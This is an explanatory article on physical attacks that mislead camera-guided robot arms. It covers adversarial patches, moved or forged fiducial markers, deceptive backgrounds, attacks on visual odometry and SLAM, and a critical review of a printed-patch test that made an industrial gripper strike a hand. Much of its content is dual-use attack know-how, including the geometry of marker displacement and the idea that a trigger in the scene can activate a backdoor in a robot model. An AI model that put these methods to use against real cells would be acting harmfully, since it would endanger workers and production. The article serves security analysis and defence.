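# Physical attacks on robot workcell vision: how placed markers, objects and obstructions mislead camera-guided robots

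## What does a camera-guided robot know about its workcell, and who can change what it sees?

A robot workcell is the bounded area containing a robot arm and the tools, fixtures, parts and sensors it uses for a job. In the simplest cells, the arm repeats one recorded motion, so every part must be in exactly the right place. A camera-guided arm, a type in use since at least 1979, can handle parts that arrive askew or a tray that someone has nudged. But it relies on camera images, and anyone who can put something in front of the lens can change them.

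The example from here on is an imagined cell in which an arm picks metal brackets out of a tray and sorts them into two boxes, large ones on the left and small ones on the right. A worker at the same bench refills the tray and carries off the full boxes, with no fence between her and the arm. One camera hangs from a post above the bench, and another is mounted on the arm's wrist, just behind the gripper. The bench also has a fiducial marker, a printed pattern of known size and identity that can be used to calculate the overhead camera's position.

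### From image to grip

A detector, usually a trained neural network, turns the overhead camera's grid of pixels into a short list of labelled boxes. *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a card-picking cell built around such a detector. The detector outputs six numbers per box: two for its position in the image, two for its height and width, one for the chance that any object is there, and one for the chance that the object is a card. Software then drops the low-scoring boxes and selects the best remaining one, reducing an image of 416 by 416 pixels, more than 170,000 in total, to six numbers.

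A box in an image is not yet a place on a bench. Pose estimation supplies that: it computes the part's position and orientation, six numbers in all, first relative to the camera and then relative to the robot's base. Write T(base, camera) for the camera's pose as measured from the base, and T(camera, part) for the part's pose as measured from the camera. Then

T(base, part) = T(base, camera) · T(camera, part)

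The first factor comes from calibration, which engineers do when they install the camera and may repeat using the marker. The second comes from the current image. An error in either one makes the robot record the wrong position for the bracket.

The result goes into the workspace model, the robot's internal record of coordinate frames, objects, obstacles and free space. A planner uses this model to compute a path that reaches the bracket and avoids the listed obstacles. A controller converts the path into motor commands and uses the joint sensors to correct deviations, and then the gripper closes. The controller corrects only departures from the planned path, so the gripper can miss the bracket even when the arm follows that path exactly.

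Each stage passes on less information than it received. In the card-picking cell, a client computer runs the detector and sends the coordinates of the card's centre to a server. While the coordinates keep changing, the server commands the arm to follow. Once they have held steady for two seconds, it commands the gripper to close, even if the position is wrong.

### Cameras and what they record

A fixed camera sees the whole tray except where the arm blocks its view, and its pose relative to the base should never change. A wrist camera sees the part up close, but its pose changes with every joint movement, so the calculation above also needs the arm's joint readings. If an attacker leaves a sheet of paper on the bench, it looks much the same to the fixed camera in every frame, while the wrist camera passes over it at changing distances and angles. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) argues that these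 changes of viewpoint significantly limit the effectiveness of flat printed patterns.

Many learned robots use both camera placements. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied such robots in simulation in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They had to work out how one printed square would look from each camera and how much of it the objects on top would hide.

Colour images do not directly measure distance, so a printed picture of a bracket may pass for a real one. A depth camera measures distance at each pixel and would show the picture as a flat sheet. The depth data helps only if the vision software uses it. Jia and colleagues fitted a depth-capable camera to their gripper, but their detector used only the three colour channels.

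Workcells also differ in when the robot takes pictures. Some robots take one picture, plan, and then move without taking another, so one bad image can be enough to mislead them. Others keep taking pictures during the approach and use them to correct the motion, a method known as visual servoing. An attack on these robots has to keep working as new images arrive, and Jia and colleagues name the steady stream of new video frames as one reason their task was hard.

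### Three kinds of controller

The bracket cell runs on separate modules, so an engineer who wants to know why the arm missed can check the boxes, the pose and the path in turn.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces most of that chain with one network that turns camera images and an instruction into motions. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that such a model may never expose a world state or a plan. The policy that Liu, Lin and colleagues used to compute their patterns, a close relative of a VLA, outputs 32 actions at a time, each a set of seven numbers, without having to produce a bracket's coordinates at any stage for someone to check.

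A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, and some robots use one to plan their steps. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026) describes a language model that turned a spoken request to cut an apple into six steps for the robot, from finding the apple to cutting it. If the planner also receives the camera image, any writing in the scene reaches the component that chooses the steps. People can read the plan, and Liu, Guo and colleagues see this kind of design as offering a natural point to check it before the robot moves.

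### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. *ANNIE* (2025), a study of attacks on robots, defines the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change θ to the sensor input X for which the robot's response to X + θ leads outside the set of safe outcomes. The change is kept small because small changes are hard to notice.

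An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err when it is in view. Its area is limited, but it can look as conspicuous as the attacker likes. According to Jia and colleagues, an attacker needs access to the internal network and the images to add pixel noise, but needs only a printer to make a patch. The patch can hide an object without touching it. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee, 2019) showed that one patch could suppress almost everything a detector would otherwise have found in the image. In principle, a sheet at the edge of the bench could make the robot record a full tray as empty.

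An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong result, such as the arm missing the bracket, dropping it or stalling. A targeted attack succeeds only if it causes the wrong result the attacker chose, such as small brackets going in the large box. When the model's output is a motion, the target can be a path. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* sets two untargeted objectives that destabilise the robot's actions and one targeted objective that steers its trajectory. Liu, Lin and colleagues use "targeted" for an attack in which the attacker chooses which object the robot will fail to handle, but not how it fails. An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reached the goal, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what the goal was.

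An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, and uses the gradients to work out how to alter each pixel to increase the error. With black-box access, the attacker can only observe inputs and outputs. Much of the practical danger probably lies between the two. Liu, Lin and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to a stand-in policy but none to the internals of the victim policy. The attacker computes the pattern on the stand-in and relies on it working on the victim policy too. This is closer to what an outsider could manage, but it still assumes the attacker has a simulator, the camera parameters, the scene depth and the reference positions of the objects.

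### Who can touch what

In the bracket cell, an attacker might reach the brackets, the labels on the tray, the fixtures, the marker, the floor or the lens. How long the tampering lasts depends on the target. A doctored label leaves with its part, a sticker on the bench may stay for weeks, and a smear on the lens spoils every frame until somebody wipes it off. An attack doesn't have to involve a computed pattern. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) lists object shapes and robots' reliance on written text among the things attackers exploit, and *Beyond the Patch* cites work that misled motion planners just by rearranging objects, so that the robot misread the layout or lost its view.

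Three people with ordinary reasons to deal with the cell differ a good deal in what they could do.

| | Visitor | Employee | Parts supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can touch | Whatever is within reach for a few minutes | Tray, fixtures, marker and lens, for whole shifts | Every part and label before delivery |
| Probably knows | Camera positions and the make of the arm | The routine, its past failures, perhaps the software | The part and its label, little about the cell |
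| Can act | Once, in company | Repeatedly, adjusting after each try | Long in advance, without watching the result |
| Main obstacle | Time | Colleagues and access records | Incoming inspection and batch records |

An employee has the best combination of access, knowledge and feedback. Employees could also sabotage the cell in cruder ways, but a misleading object is easier to deny because a stray sticker looks like an accident. Suppliers deserve more attention than a focus on fences and badges would suggest, because their parts enter the cell by design.

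Published threat models do not always fit any one of these people. Jia and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the detector's structure and parameters, learn how the server generates commands, and alter the cards, but cannot change any program. In their scenario, visitors present the cards. A visitor can bring an altered card but would not normally have the detector's parameters, and someone who can read files on the client computer is more of an insider. It is plausible for an attacker to have both the card and the parameters if a visitor and an insider work together, or if the cell runs a model that anyone can download.

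An attacker's aim matters as much as their identity. Participants in agROBOfood's *Robot Security Study*, from a European project on farm and food robots, named safety, the production process and data as what robotics companies typically try to protect. An attacker who deceives a camera may want to stop the line, make the robot handle the wrong part, cause damage or injure someone, and these aims are not equally hard to achieve. Almost any failure will stop a line. Putting small brackets in the large box takes a particular error, repeated without anyone noticing. To injure the worker, the attacker has to make the arm move to where she is while she is there, and do harm despite its safety functions, the certified mechanisms such as force limits that apply whatever the task software commands. Jia and colleagues chose injury as the aim in their experiment, in which a gripper closes on a hand.

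### Other routes in

Robot security has mostly focused on computers. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft analysis for a widely used robot software framework, lists sensors among the general ways into a robot and briefly notes that people may use them to inject malicious data. But for a pick-and-place arm that works alongside people, the physical entry points it lists are debug ports, an internal bus and hidden test points, with nothing on the bench included. Its remedies for a spoofed sensor include signing the sensor's data, which doesn't protect against a misleading label because the signature on the camera's picture would still be valid.

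Network intrusion is the best-documented alternative to a physical attack. IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* describes a chain of six vulnerabilities that could let an attacker remotely change the safety limits of Universal Robots arms and disable their emergency buttons, neither of which a placed object can do. A camera can help defend against such an intruder. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) uses an overhead camera as an independent check on a robot's reported data, because an intruder who replays old measurements can make a tampered process look normal. A plant that adopts this check has another reason to care about what is in the camera's view.

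Editing a camera's video falls between attacking the network and changing the physical scene. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) mentions an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports an experiment in which the robot-safety company Robocurve altered the camera images before they reached the models controlling the arms, so that a doll appeared as an apple. To repeat this, an attacker would need access to the images somewhere between the camera and the models.

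Attacks that use light or interference don't require such access, but they do require equipment. The examples in *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) include laser spots and injected electromagnetic signals. These attacks generally stop when the device is switched off, whereas a sticker works without power or anyone nearby.

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the model during training so that it misbehaves when a trigger appears. The trigger may be an ordinary object placed in the workcell, but it works only because of the earlier tampering. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used physical triggers to send arms to the wrong part or the wrong box, while the arms worked normally when no trigger was present. Liu, Guo and colleagues classify attacks by the first boundary the attacker breaches, so they put backdoors under the supply chain whatever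 the trigger looks like. By the same rule, they separate a patch, which corrupts perception, from a written sign, which the camera reads correctly but the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The two are similar for whoever guards the workcell, because someone has to bring either one in.

### Has it happened?

A search of news reports found no real case of deliberate physical deception in a workcell. All ten results were about researchers' demonstrations. The search did not cover incident databases, which may contain cases. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), sponsored by VicOne, a security firm that sells protection, also cites no attack on a working cell. It warns of manipulated perception and cites research demonstrations and disclosed software flaws.

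It is hard to say how reassuring this is. A bracket in the wrong box looks like a calibration fault, and a cell that logs coordinates but deletes its images keeps no evidence to show otherwise. Plants also have little reason to publicise sabotage. But someone who wants to stop a line and can already reach it may find it easier to pull a cable, so perhaps nobody has tried anything more sophisticated. Attacks on perception and sensors make up 29 of the 58 attack records that Liu, Guo and colleagues collected, but they caution that such counts measure researchers' attention rather than how often attacks occur.

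## How can a false or moved marker shift the robot's whole workspace?

The robot's software works out the positions of every bracket, the tray and both boxes from the fiducial marker on the bench, so an error about the marker can shift all of those positions at once. By contrast, if a detector mislabels one bracket, the arm mishandles only that bracket. An attacker needs no computed pattern or access to a neural network to cause the shift, and may only have to peel off the marker sticker and put it back slightly askew.

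### From a black square to a pose

AprilTag and ArUco markers, two widely used designs, are flat black squares with a grid of black and white cells inside. Olson's *AprilTag* describes how software calculates a position from a picture of such a square.

The software first looks for the tag's square border. At every pixel it measures how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction, groups pixels whose changes point the same way, and fits a straight line to each group. Then it searches for four lines that meet end to end around a dark interior. Olson's method allows large gaps between the lines so that it can still detect a tag with a partly covered border, but this also produces many false candidates. In a sample picture of two tags, the search found four candidates, one of them formed partly by the edge of the paper.

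The corners are the points where the fitted lines cross. Each line is fitted to many pixels, so the software can locate a corner to within a small fraction of a pixel. From the four corners it computes a homography, a 3×3 matrix that maps any point on the flat tag to the matching point in the image. It uses this matrix to find each cell, then judges whether the cell is black or white by comparing it with the border. Finally, it looks up the resulting bits in a list of valid codes and rejects candidates that don't have one. As *Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers* (2025) outlines, ArUco finds its squares by picking out high-contrast regions, then reads the code in much the same way.

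The last step is the pose. The shape of the square in the image shows how the tag tilts, since the nearer edge looks longer. Distance is harder, because a small tag close to the lens and a large one far away can produce identical images. The software therefore needs two facts from outside the image: the camera's focal length and the tag's printed size. For a tag that squarely faces the camera,

Z = f · L / l

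where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, L the true length of the tag's side and l its length in the image. A 50 mm tag that spans 62.5 pixels, seen by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is 0.8 m away.

### One bad link in the chain

Some cells use a marker as the origin for other positions. Suppose the engineer has recorded where each of the two boxes lies relative to the bench marker. The robot then finds a box by multiplying three poses:

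T(base, target) = T(base, camera) · T(camera, marker) · T(marker, target)

T(marker, target) is the engineer's record of where a target sits relative to the marker. A mistake in the record for one box misplaces that box, but a mistake about the marker misplaces everything recorded relative to it, and a mistake about the camera misplaces everything the camera measures.

Suppose someone re-tapes the marker in the same spot but turns it by 2° (0.0349 radians). The robot's record of an object's position then shifts by about the object's distance from the marker's centre times the angle in radians. For a box 0.8 m away, the shift is about 0.8 × 0.0349 = 0.028 m, or 28 mm, even though the box hasn't moved. For a box 0.1 m away, it is only about 3.5 mm, so engineers can limit this kind of error by putting markers close to the things they locate.

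A wrongly sized tag causes a different error, and a printer can produce one by accident when it shrinks a page to fit the paper. Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav Initialization*, a user guide for the company's four-legged robot Spot, explains that Spot treats every tag as a 146 mm square, so it will infer the wrong position from a tag of any other size. Each side of a tag printed 5% too small would be about 7 mm short, which few people would notice on a wall.

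If the 50 mm tag is printed at 47.5 mm, its side spans 59.4 pixels instead of 62.5 at a true distance of 0.8 m. The software still uses L = 50 mm, so it calculates a distance of 1,000 × 50 / 59.4, or about 842 mm. A difference of about three pixels thus produces an error of 42 mm. If the camera looks straight down, the robot records the marker and both boxes 42 mm too low, and a gripper sent to that height could press into the bench.

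The marker in the bracket cell has another job, which is to help the software calculate the overhead camera's position:

T(base, camera) = T(base, marker) · T(camera, marker)⁻¹

The −1 reverses a pose, converting the marker's position as seen from the camera into the camera's position as seen from the marker. T(base, marker) is a stored value, so if someone has slid the marker 30 mm to the left since the engineer stored that value, the software places the camera and every bracket it sees 30 mm too far to the right. With the undersized tag, the software places the camera 42 mm too high, so brackets whose distance it measures correctly appear above the bench in the workspace model.

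This second use is probably more troublesome, because a calibration error stays in the stored camera pose after someone has put the marker back, whereas an error in the origin for the boxes lasts only as long as the marker is out of place. The model also looks sound, because the brackets keep their correct distances from one another and from the tray, and only their positions relative to the arm are wrong. A plant that logs each calibration can at least see that its camera appears to have moved 30 mm on a day when nobody touched it.

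### What a valid code shows

The codes on these tags have built-in error correction, but this does not make them secure. One of Olson's families has 2,221 valid codes of 36 cells each. Any two differ in at least 10 cells (a Hamming distance of at least 10), however the tag is rotated. If glare or dirt flips up to four cells, the nearest valid code is still the right one. Olson also rejected very simple patterns, since a plain black square often appears in ordinary scenes. He used 180,829 photographs containing none of his tags to check how often the software falsely detected one.

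Error correction that accepts up to four wrong cells instead of none makes a random pattern tens of thousands of times more likely to pass as a tag, although the chance remains well under 1%. These odds apply only to accidental matches. A forger prints a valid code exactly, so the software has nothing to correct and may read the copy more easily than a scuffed original. Spot uses a standard public family of codes, and Boston Dynamics gives customers a set to print.

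Newer designs share the limitation. Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *BlobBoards*, replace the square with a dense field of soft-edged blobs and match hundreds of them to a reference pattern. They write that these matches "certify identity", meaning that the software can identify which pattern is in view. A faithful copy of the pattern would presumably match too.

Someone can tamper with a tag by moving, copying or hiding it. Boston Dynamics warns its customers about the same three conditions for reliability reasons. It tells them to tape tags down securely because a recorded mission may fail to replay if one moves. It also tells them to use each tag only once per mission and to avoid places where something will block the view of the tag.

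A moved tag still has the right code and size, so checking the tag itself won't show that it has moved. A copied tag gives the software two poses for one identity. The software can easily reject duplicates, but only while both tags are in view. If the attacker covers the original before putting up the copy, the effect is the same as moving the tag. Hiding a tag without replacing it removes a reference, and the cell may then stop or continue with the last stored pose. The missing tag can look like an ordinary detection failure. In tests by Pritts and colleagues without an attacker, software detected 74% of AprilTags and 58% of ArUco markers, compared with 80% for their own boards.

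Six brief searches found no published experiment in which someone forged or moved a marker and measured what a real robot then did, though one may exist. The workspace shift follows from geometry and hardly needs a test, but the geometry doesn't show how often a working cell would detect the error.

The nearest case involves a drone. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) describes an attacker who falsifies the camera images of a drone as it approaches an ArUco landing mark. The attacker chooses a false position for the mark, then reverses the pose calculation to work out where its centre should appear in the fake image and how large the mark should be. This attack requires control of the image stream, but a person at a robot's workbench could cause a similar error by sliding the printed marker.

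### Tags that are harder to fake

Li (2025), in *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks*, proposes displaying tags on a screen or with lights so that they can change. In Li's example, cameras at a road junction locate a self-driving bus by a tag on its roof. If the cameras detect two tags with the same identity, they report the duplicate to the bus. The bus then switches to a new pattern and sends the cameras its code, and they ignore whichever tag fails to change. A quick attacker could copy the new pattern, so Li suggests setting in advance the moment when the tag will change and the cameras will photograph it.

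The note is short and contains no experiment. *AprilTags 3D* (2020) had already put screens showing tags on robots so that each could signal its state to the others. Li adds the use of a change of tag as proof of identity, which depends on a message channel that the attacker can't imitate.

Li thinks that closed sites such as warehouses are unlikely to need any of this, because the operator controls every tag. That reasoning holds for strangers but is less convincing for the bracket cell, where an employee can reach the marker for whole shifts and a supplier's labels come in with every delivery. A changing tag would be a poor remedy there anyway, because if an employee moved the genuine screen by 30 mm, it would still show the right code at the right moment.

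Another approach is to make a marker that nobody can reproduce. *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (2021) proposes markers that reflect circularly polarised ultraviolet or infrared light, so people can't see them and an attacker needs special equipment to find them. The paper acknowledges that an attacker with this equipment might still suppress the genuine markers and add false ones that mislead a robot reading only the pattern from a distance. A close inspection, perhaps by a dedicated robot at regular intervals, would expose the fakes because they can't reproduce the material's fine structure. The paper leaves a full security analysis to future work. Its method addresses forged markers, but detecting a genuine marker in the wrong place would require a check on its position.

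### Do several markers solve the problem?

One possible defense is to use more than one marker. Suppose three markers form a triangle on the bench, each is measured to within about 2 mm, and the software has stored their layout. If someone slides one marker by 30 mm, its measured position will differ from the position predicted from the other two by far more than the measurement noise. The software can also identify which marker moved, because the distance between the other two still matches the stored layout.

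That protects against a single clumsy change. With only two markers, a mismatch would show that one had moved but not which one. With three, an attacker can shift two by the same amount in the same direction, so the moved markers form the majority and the software rejects the one still in its correct place.

The 2 mm figure should be checked in each cell. Pritts and colleagues tested their boards against a motion-capture system and report median position errors of 3.6 to 5.0 mm. They say this is 89% lower than AprilTag's error on small boards and 70% lower on large ones, which implies median AprilTag errors of roughly 33 to 45 mm and 12 to 17 mm, respectively. Under such conditions, a 30 mm shift could be hard to distinguish from measurement error. A large tag close to a good camera should give much smaller errors, and averaging many images of a still marker helps, but a plant needs to measure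 its own scatter before it can set a sensible alarm threshold.

A more basic problem is that the consistency check cannot detect movement of a support that all the markers share. Designers often have good reasons to mount markers together. *Precision Landing of a UAV on a Moving Platform for Outdoor Applications* (2022) describes a landing pad with "bundles", groups of markers in a fixed arrangement that together act as one, in three sizes so that the drone always has at least one group in view. A workcell might carry its three markers on a single metal plate for similar convenience. If someone slides that plate by 30 mm or turns it by 2°, the markers keep their distances from one another and the check still passes, however many markers the plate carries.

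Printing errors can go undetected in the same way. If all three markers are on one sheet and the sheet is printed 5% too small, each marker appears about 5% farther away than it is. The software also overestimates the gaps between the markers by the same proportion, which cancels the shrinkage. The layout therefore matches the record, even though the whole sheet seems to be 42 mm too far from the camera.

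The cell needs a reference that doesn't move with the plate. One option is a marker on the robot's own pedestal. Another is a fixed post that the arm touches with a probe, so that the joint sensors give its position without the camera. The camera pose recorded at installation also helps, but a mismatch shows only that either the camera or the plate has moved. The arm can settle which by holding a marker on its gripper at a known position while the camera measures it. This compares the camera directly with the joint sensors and doesn't rely on anything on the bench. An attacker would then have to falsify separate references so that they still agreed, which is much harder than nudging a plate.

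### Systems without markers

A robot can also locate itself using natural features, such as the grain of the bench or the edges of the tray, which an attacker can't peel off like a marker. Given a reasonable first guess of its position, Spot can find its place on a stored map without tags by comparing the surrounding geometry and texture with the map, though Boston Dynamics notes that this works poorly in bland hallways. Software that relies on natural features generally looks for the same details in several images and infers the camera positions from them. An attacker can interfere by adding details that the software matches incorrectly.

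*Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on learned models that estimate camera poses from a few photographs of an object on a flat surface. These models depend heavily on the surface, which fills much of each picture. The attack places the object on a disc made of identical wedges, which looks nearly the same from several sides. Because the backgrounds match, a model estimates that the cameras all point in almost the same direction, even when the photographs were taken from different sides of the object.

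For the physical test, the researchers arranged five industrial cameras around the disc, 20 to 50 cm away, and photographed 24 objects ranging from fruit to model vehicles. A calibration board supplied the true camera poses. One disc had wedges of ordinary scanned desktop texture. They computed the other disc's texture with full access to one model, DUSt3R, then tested it on five others as black boxes. The figures below give the share of camera pairs for which the model estimated the relative rotation to within 15° of the true value.

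| Model | Normal desktop | Disc of ordinary texture | Disc with computed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R (white-box) | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| MASt3R | 99% | 45% | 6% |
| Ray Diffusion | 79% | 29% | 6% |
| Ray Regression | 79% | 27% | 10% |
| PoseDiffusion | 64% | 19% | 14% |
| RelPose++ | 57% | 30% | 20% |

The middle column is more surprising because that disc required no access to any model. Its effect was uneven, however, with DUSt3R's score having a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across object categories. Everyday repetitive patterns did far less harm. In rendered scenes, DUSt3R was 89% to 97% correct with woven fabric and tiled surfaces, compared with 97% for the desktop, so a plant has no reason to replace a tiled bench top.

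The test didn't use a robot, and the result doesn't apply to every cell. The bracket cell stores the pose of its overhead camera, so it doesn't need to infer it from the background. The attack matters to a cell that uses a learned model to estimate camera positions from images, perhaps to avoid calibration. In such a cell, a patterned mat under the tray might be enough for the attack. The discs in the test were 30 and 40 cm across, which is large for a sticker but normal for a mat.

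### Cameras that track their own motion

Visual odometry estimates how a camera has moved by comparing successive images. An arm on a wheeled base may depend on it to reach the bench, but an arm on a fixed base has little use for it because the joint sensors already give the wrist camera's motion. The method multiplies many small motions together, one per pair of images, to form a long frame chain, so any bad estimate shifts all the later positions.

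Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, were among the first to attack this chain with a pattern in the scene. They simulated a drone flying towards a building with a 30 m square pattern on its side, which filled 22% of the average image. On flights not used to compute the pattern, the position error after 10 m reached 61% of the distance flown, 2.4 times the error without the pattern. A smaller pattern that filled 7.5% of the image raised the error to only 1.2 times its normal level.

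The rest of their results are weaker. When the simulated drone steered by its own estimates, the error after 45 m was 71% of the distance, but it would have been about 63% without the pattern. They also recorded a real drone in an indoor arena and appear to have added the pattern to the footage by computer. On unseen flights of about 1.56 m, the pattern raised the error from roughly 23 cm to 30 cm. An extra 7 cm could make a robot arm miss a tray, but the experiment apparently didn't test a printed pattern.

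Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, tested the idea on real vehicles and robots. They attacked visual SLAM, in which a machine builds a map from camera images while locating itself on it. Such systems pick out distinctive points and look for the same points in the next image, without checking whether each point is a reliable part of the scene. The researchers put a pattern of many identical small features beside a road and drove past with a common SLAM program running. The program matched points elsewhere in the image correctly but confused those inside the pattern with one another, despite a standard step that discards outlying matches.

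For the full attack, they hid such features in ordinary-looking posters and tuned them to images of the place. They assumed the attacker could collect these images with the same hardware as the victim's. They report localisation errors of up to 713% in the worst case. They also built a defence that checks each frame for abnormal texture and selects features across several frames, and they report that it detects the attack and makes localisation more reliable.

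Two other attacks are less relevant to a bench. *DAP* (Zhang and Mori) used a pattern whose content drifts steadily in one direction, which the software can mistake for the camera's own motion, but tested it only in simulation. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (Li and Shang, 2026) made a robot's place-recognition software retrieve the wrong stored location by altering the query images, which an attacker would need access to.

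## What happened when a printed patch was tested on an industrial arm?

A moved marker misleads a robot through geometry alone, but a printed patch has to exploit something a neural network has learned. In 2022 Jia and colleagues stuck such patches on cards and held them out to a Universal Robots UR10e, an industrial arm whose job was to take the card. Patches meant to make the gripper strike the person's hand instead succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, and patches that only had to cause some error succeeded in 18 of 20. The researchers knew of no earlier attack of this kind on a real industrial system.

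### The card picker

An industrial company had developed the robot's vision software as a case study and presented it at a 2019 conference on the future of AI in industry. When a visitor waves, a camera beside the arm detects the motion and starts the system. A second camera, on top of the gripper, then streams images to the detector, and the arm follows the card until the card's reported position is steady for two seconds.

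The software ignores detections below a set confidence and discards one-off jumps in position, so a patch that fools the detector for a single frame has no effect. But once the robot registers the card as ready to grip, the detector stops processing images, so later images can't correct the position or stop the grip.

### How a detector reports a location

The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used network for finding objects in live video. It divides each image into square cells at three scales, 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide, to find large, medium and small objects. An image of 416 × 416 pixels is divided into grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52, or 3,549 cells in all. The network proposes boxes for every cell and scores each box.

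Neighbouring cells often propose nearly the same box around the same card. The software drops boxes that score below a cut-off, then removes duplicates by keeping only the best of any boxes that overlap heavily. This second step is called non-maximum suppression. *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020), which also used YOLOv3, set the cut-off at 0.3 and counted an object as undetected if its best box scored lower.

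The arm therefore receives the position of the selected box's centre. An attacker can shift that position by distorting the selected box or by making the system select a different one.

### Why moving a card is harder than hiding it

Suppose the highest-scoring box on the card scores 0.99, the highest-scoring box on the hand scores 0.05, and the cut-off is 0.5. To hide the card, a patch has to push every box on the card below 0.5. The arm then has nothing to fetch. To send the arm to the hand, the patch must also lift a box on the hand from 0.05 to above 0.5, even though the patch is on the card. This is possible because the network uses a wide area of the image to score each box.

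Earlier research had found the same difference in difficulty. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that hid objects from YOLOv2, the previous version, at distances of up to 30 feet (about 9 m). It offers only preliminary results for stickers that made the detector report objects that weren't there. Lee also worked on suppressing detections, and demonstrated this on live webcam video.

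Selecting only the highest-scoring box also makes the attack harder to compute. White-box attackers use the model's gradients to decide how to change the pixels, but a small change usually leaves the same box with the highest score, so the gradients don't show which changes would help. Jia and colleagues avoided this by working with the scores before the software selects a box. They aimed to lower the scores wherever the detector saw the card and raise them where it saw the hand, far enough to pass the robot's confidence check.

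The goals of hiding the card and moving the detection to the hand partly conflicted. The version of the patch that hid the card most completely did not always move the detection. The patch's position in the image also mattered, although the researchers had wanted it to work anywhere. They suspect that the detector sometimes misidentified the patch itself as a small card.

The two-second rule makes a targeted attack even harder, because the false position has to stay steady for that long. Suppose the camera delivers 30 frames a second and the patch puts the detection on the hand in 95% of them. If the frames were independent, the chance of the patch succeeding in 60 frames in a row would be only about 5%. Consecutive frames are similar, so the true odds are better.

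### The results

Jia and colleagues first added the patches by computer to 30 test photographs of people holding cards. Then they printed patches and tried them on the arm.

| Test | Attacker's goal | Successes | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Any wrong position | 30 of 30 (100%) | The reported centre moved at all |
| Photographs | Position on the hand | 7 of 30 (23.33%) | The detector reported the hand as the card |
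| Arm | Any error | 18 of 20 (90%) | Not defined separately |
| Arm | Hand strike | 5 of 20 (25%) | The gripper hit the hand |

The 100% in the first row is based on a very generous definition, which counted any displacement of the reported centre. The smallest was half a pixel in an image 2,000 pixels wide. If a business card 85 mm wide filled a quarter of that width, half a pixel would be less than 0.1 mm, too little to make a gripper miss.

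The average displacement was 445 pixels, but this figure combines cards detected in the wrong place with cards that weren't detected. When the detector found no card, the software returned the corner of the image as the position, which is 1,250 pixels from a card in the middle of the image. Eleven such cards out of 30 would produce an average of about 458 pixels, even if the other 19 detections hadn't moved. The paper gives no breakdown, so it's unclear how often the patch moved a detection and how often it prevented one.

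In some photographs the targeted attack was unlikely to succeed because the detector didn't detect the hand. Jia and colleagues suggest that the lighting or a background of similar colour caused this. A real attacker would have the same difficulty and couldn't control how the person holds the card.

The targeted patches caused an error in every attempt on the arm. Even in the 15 attempts that missed the hand, the gripper closed somewhere other than on the card. Jia and colleagues also noticed that the gripper could fail to take a patched card even when the detector had drawn the right box around it. They think the patch made the predictions jump about, and that a delay between camera and gripper made this worse. An attacker who only wants to stop the robot from working may therefore not need to create a convincing false position if they can make the predicted position unstable.

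### What the 57.5% means

Jia and colleagues also give an overall success rate of 57.5% for the physical tests. They added the 18 untargeted successes to the five targeted ones and divided by all 40 attempts:

(18 + 5) / 40 = 57.5%

This figure depends on how many attempts of each kind they chose to make, so it doesn't describe either attack. With 30 untargeted attempts and ten targeted ones, the same two success rates would have given about 74%. The targeted rate of 25% is the relevant one for assessing danger to a worker's hand, and the untargeted rate of 90% is the relevant one for lost production. Their overall "fooling rate" of 95% has the same flaw, since it pools the 18 untargeted successes with all 20 targeted attempts.

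It is a little unclear what the 90% measures. The only definition of success given for the physical test is that the gripper hits a hand. If that also applied to the untargeted attempts, the gripper would have hit the hand 18 times with a patch that wasn't aimed at it and only five times with one that was, which is hard to believe. Presumably an untargeted attempt succeeded when the gripper failed to take the card.

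Jia and colleagues argue that 57.5% may seem low but is very high for a safety-critical system. That is a fair point about the hand strikes alone, since no plant would accept a robot that hit a hand in one out of four handovers. They report no contact forces, so the test shows where the gripper went but not how badly it could have hurt someone. The arm's safety functions stayed in place, which was part of the reason the researchers could involve people at all.

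### How strong is the evidence?

The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 11% to 47% for five successes in 20, and about 70% to 97% for 18 in 20. These ranges assume that the attempts were independent. If one person held the same few cards under the same lights, as seems likely in a laboratory, the results are weaker evidence about other people and other rooms. The paper doesn't report how many different patches, cards or people the physical test involved.

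A bigger weakness is the lack of a control. Jia and colleagues report no series of grips without a patch. They show one frame in which the detector finds an unpatched card with 99.23% confidence, but that doesn't show that the arm gripped the card successfully. They also report no attempts with a blank sheet or a random print of the same size, which would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the card.

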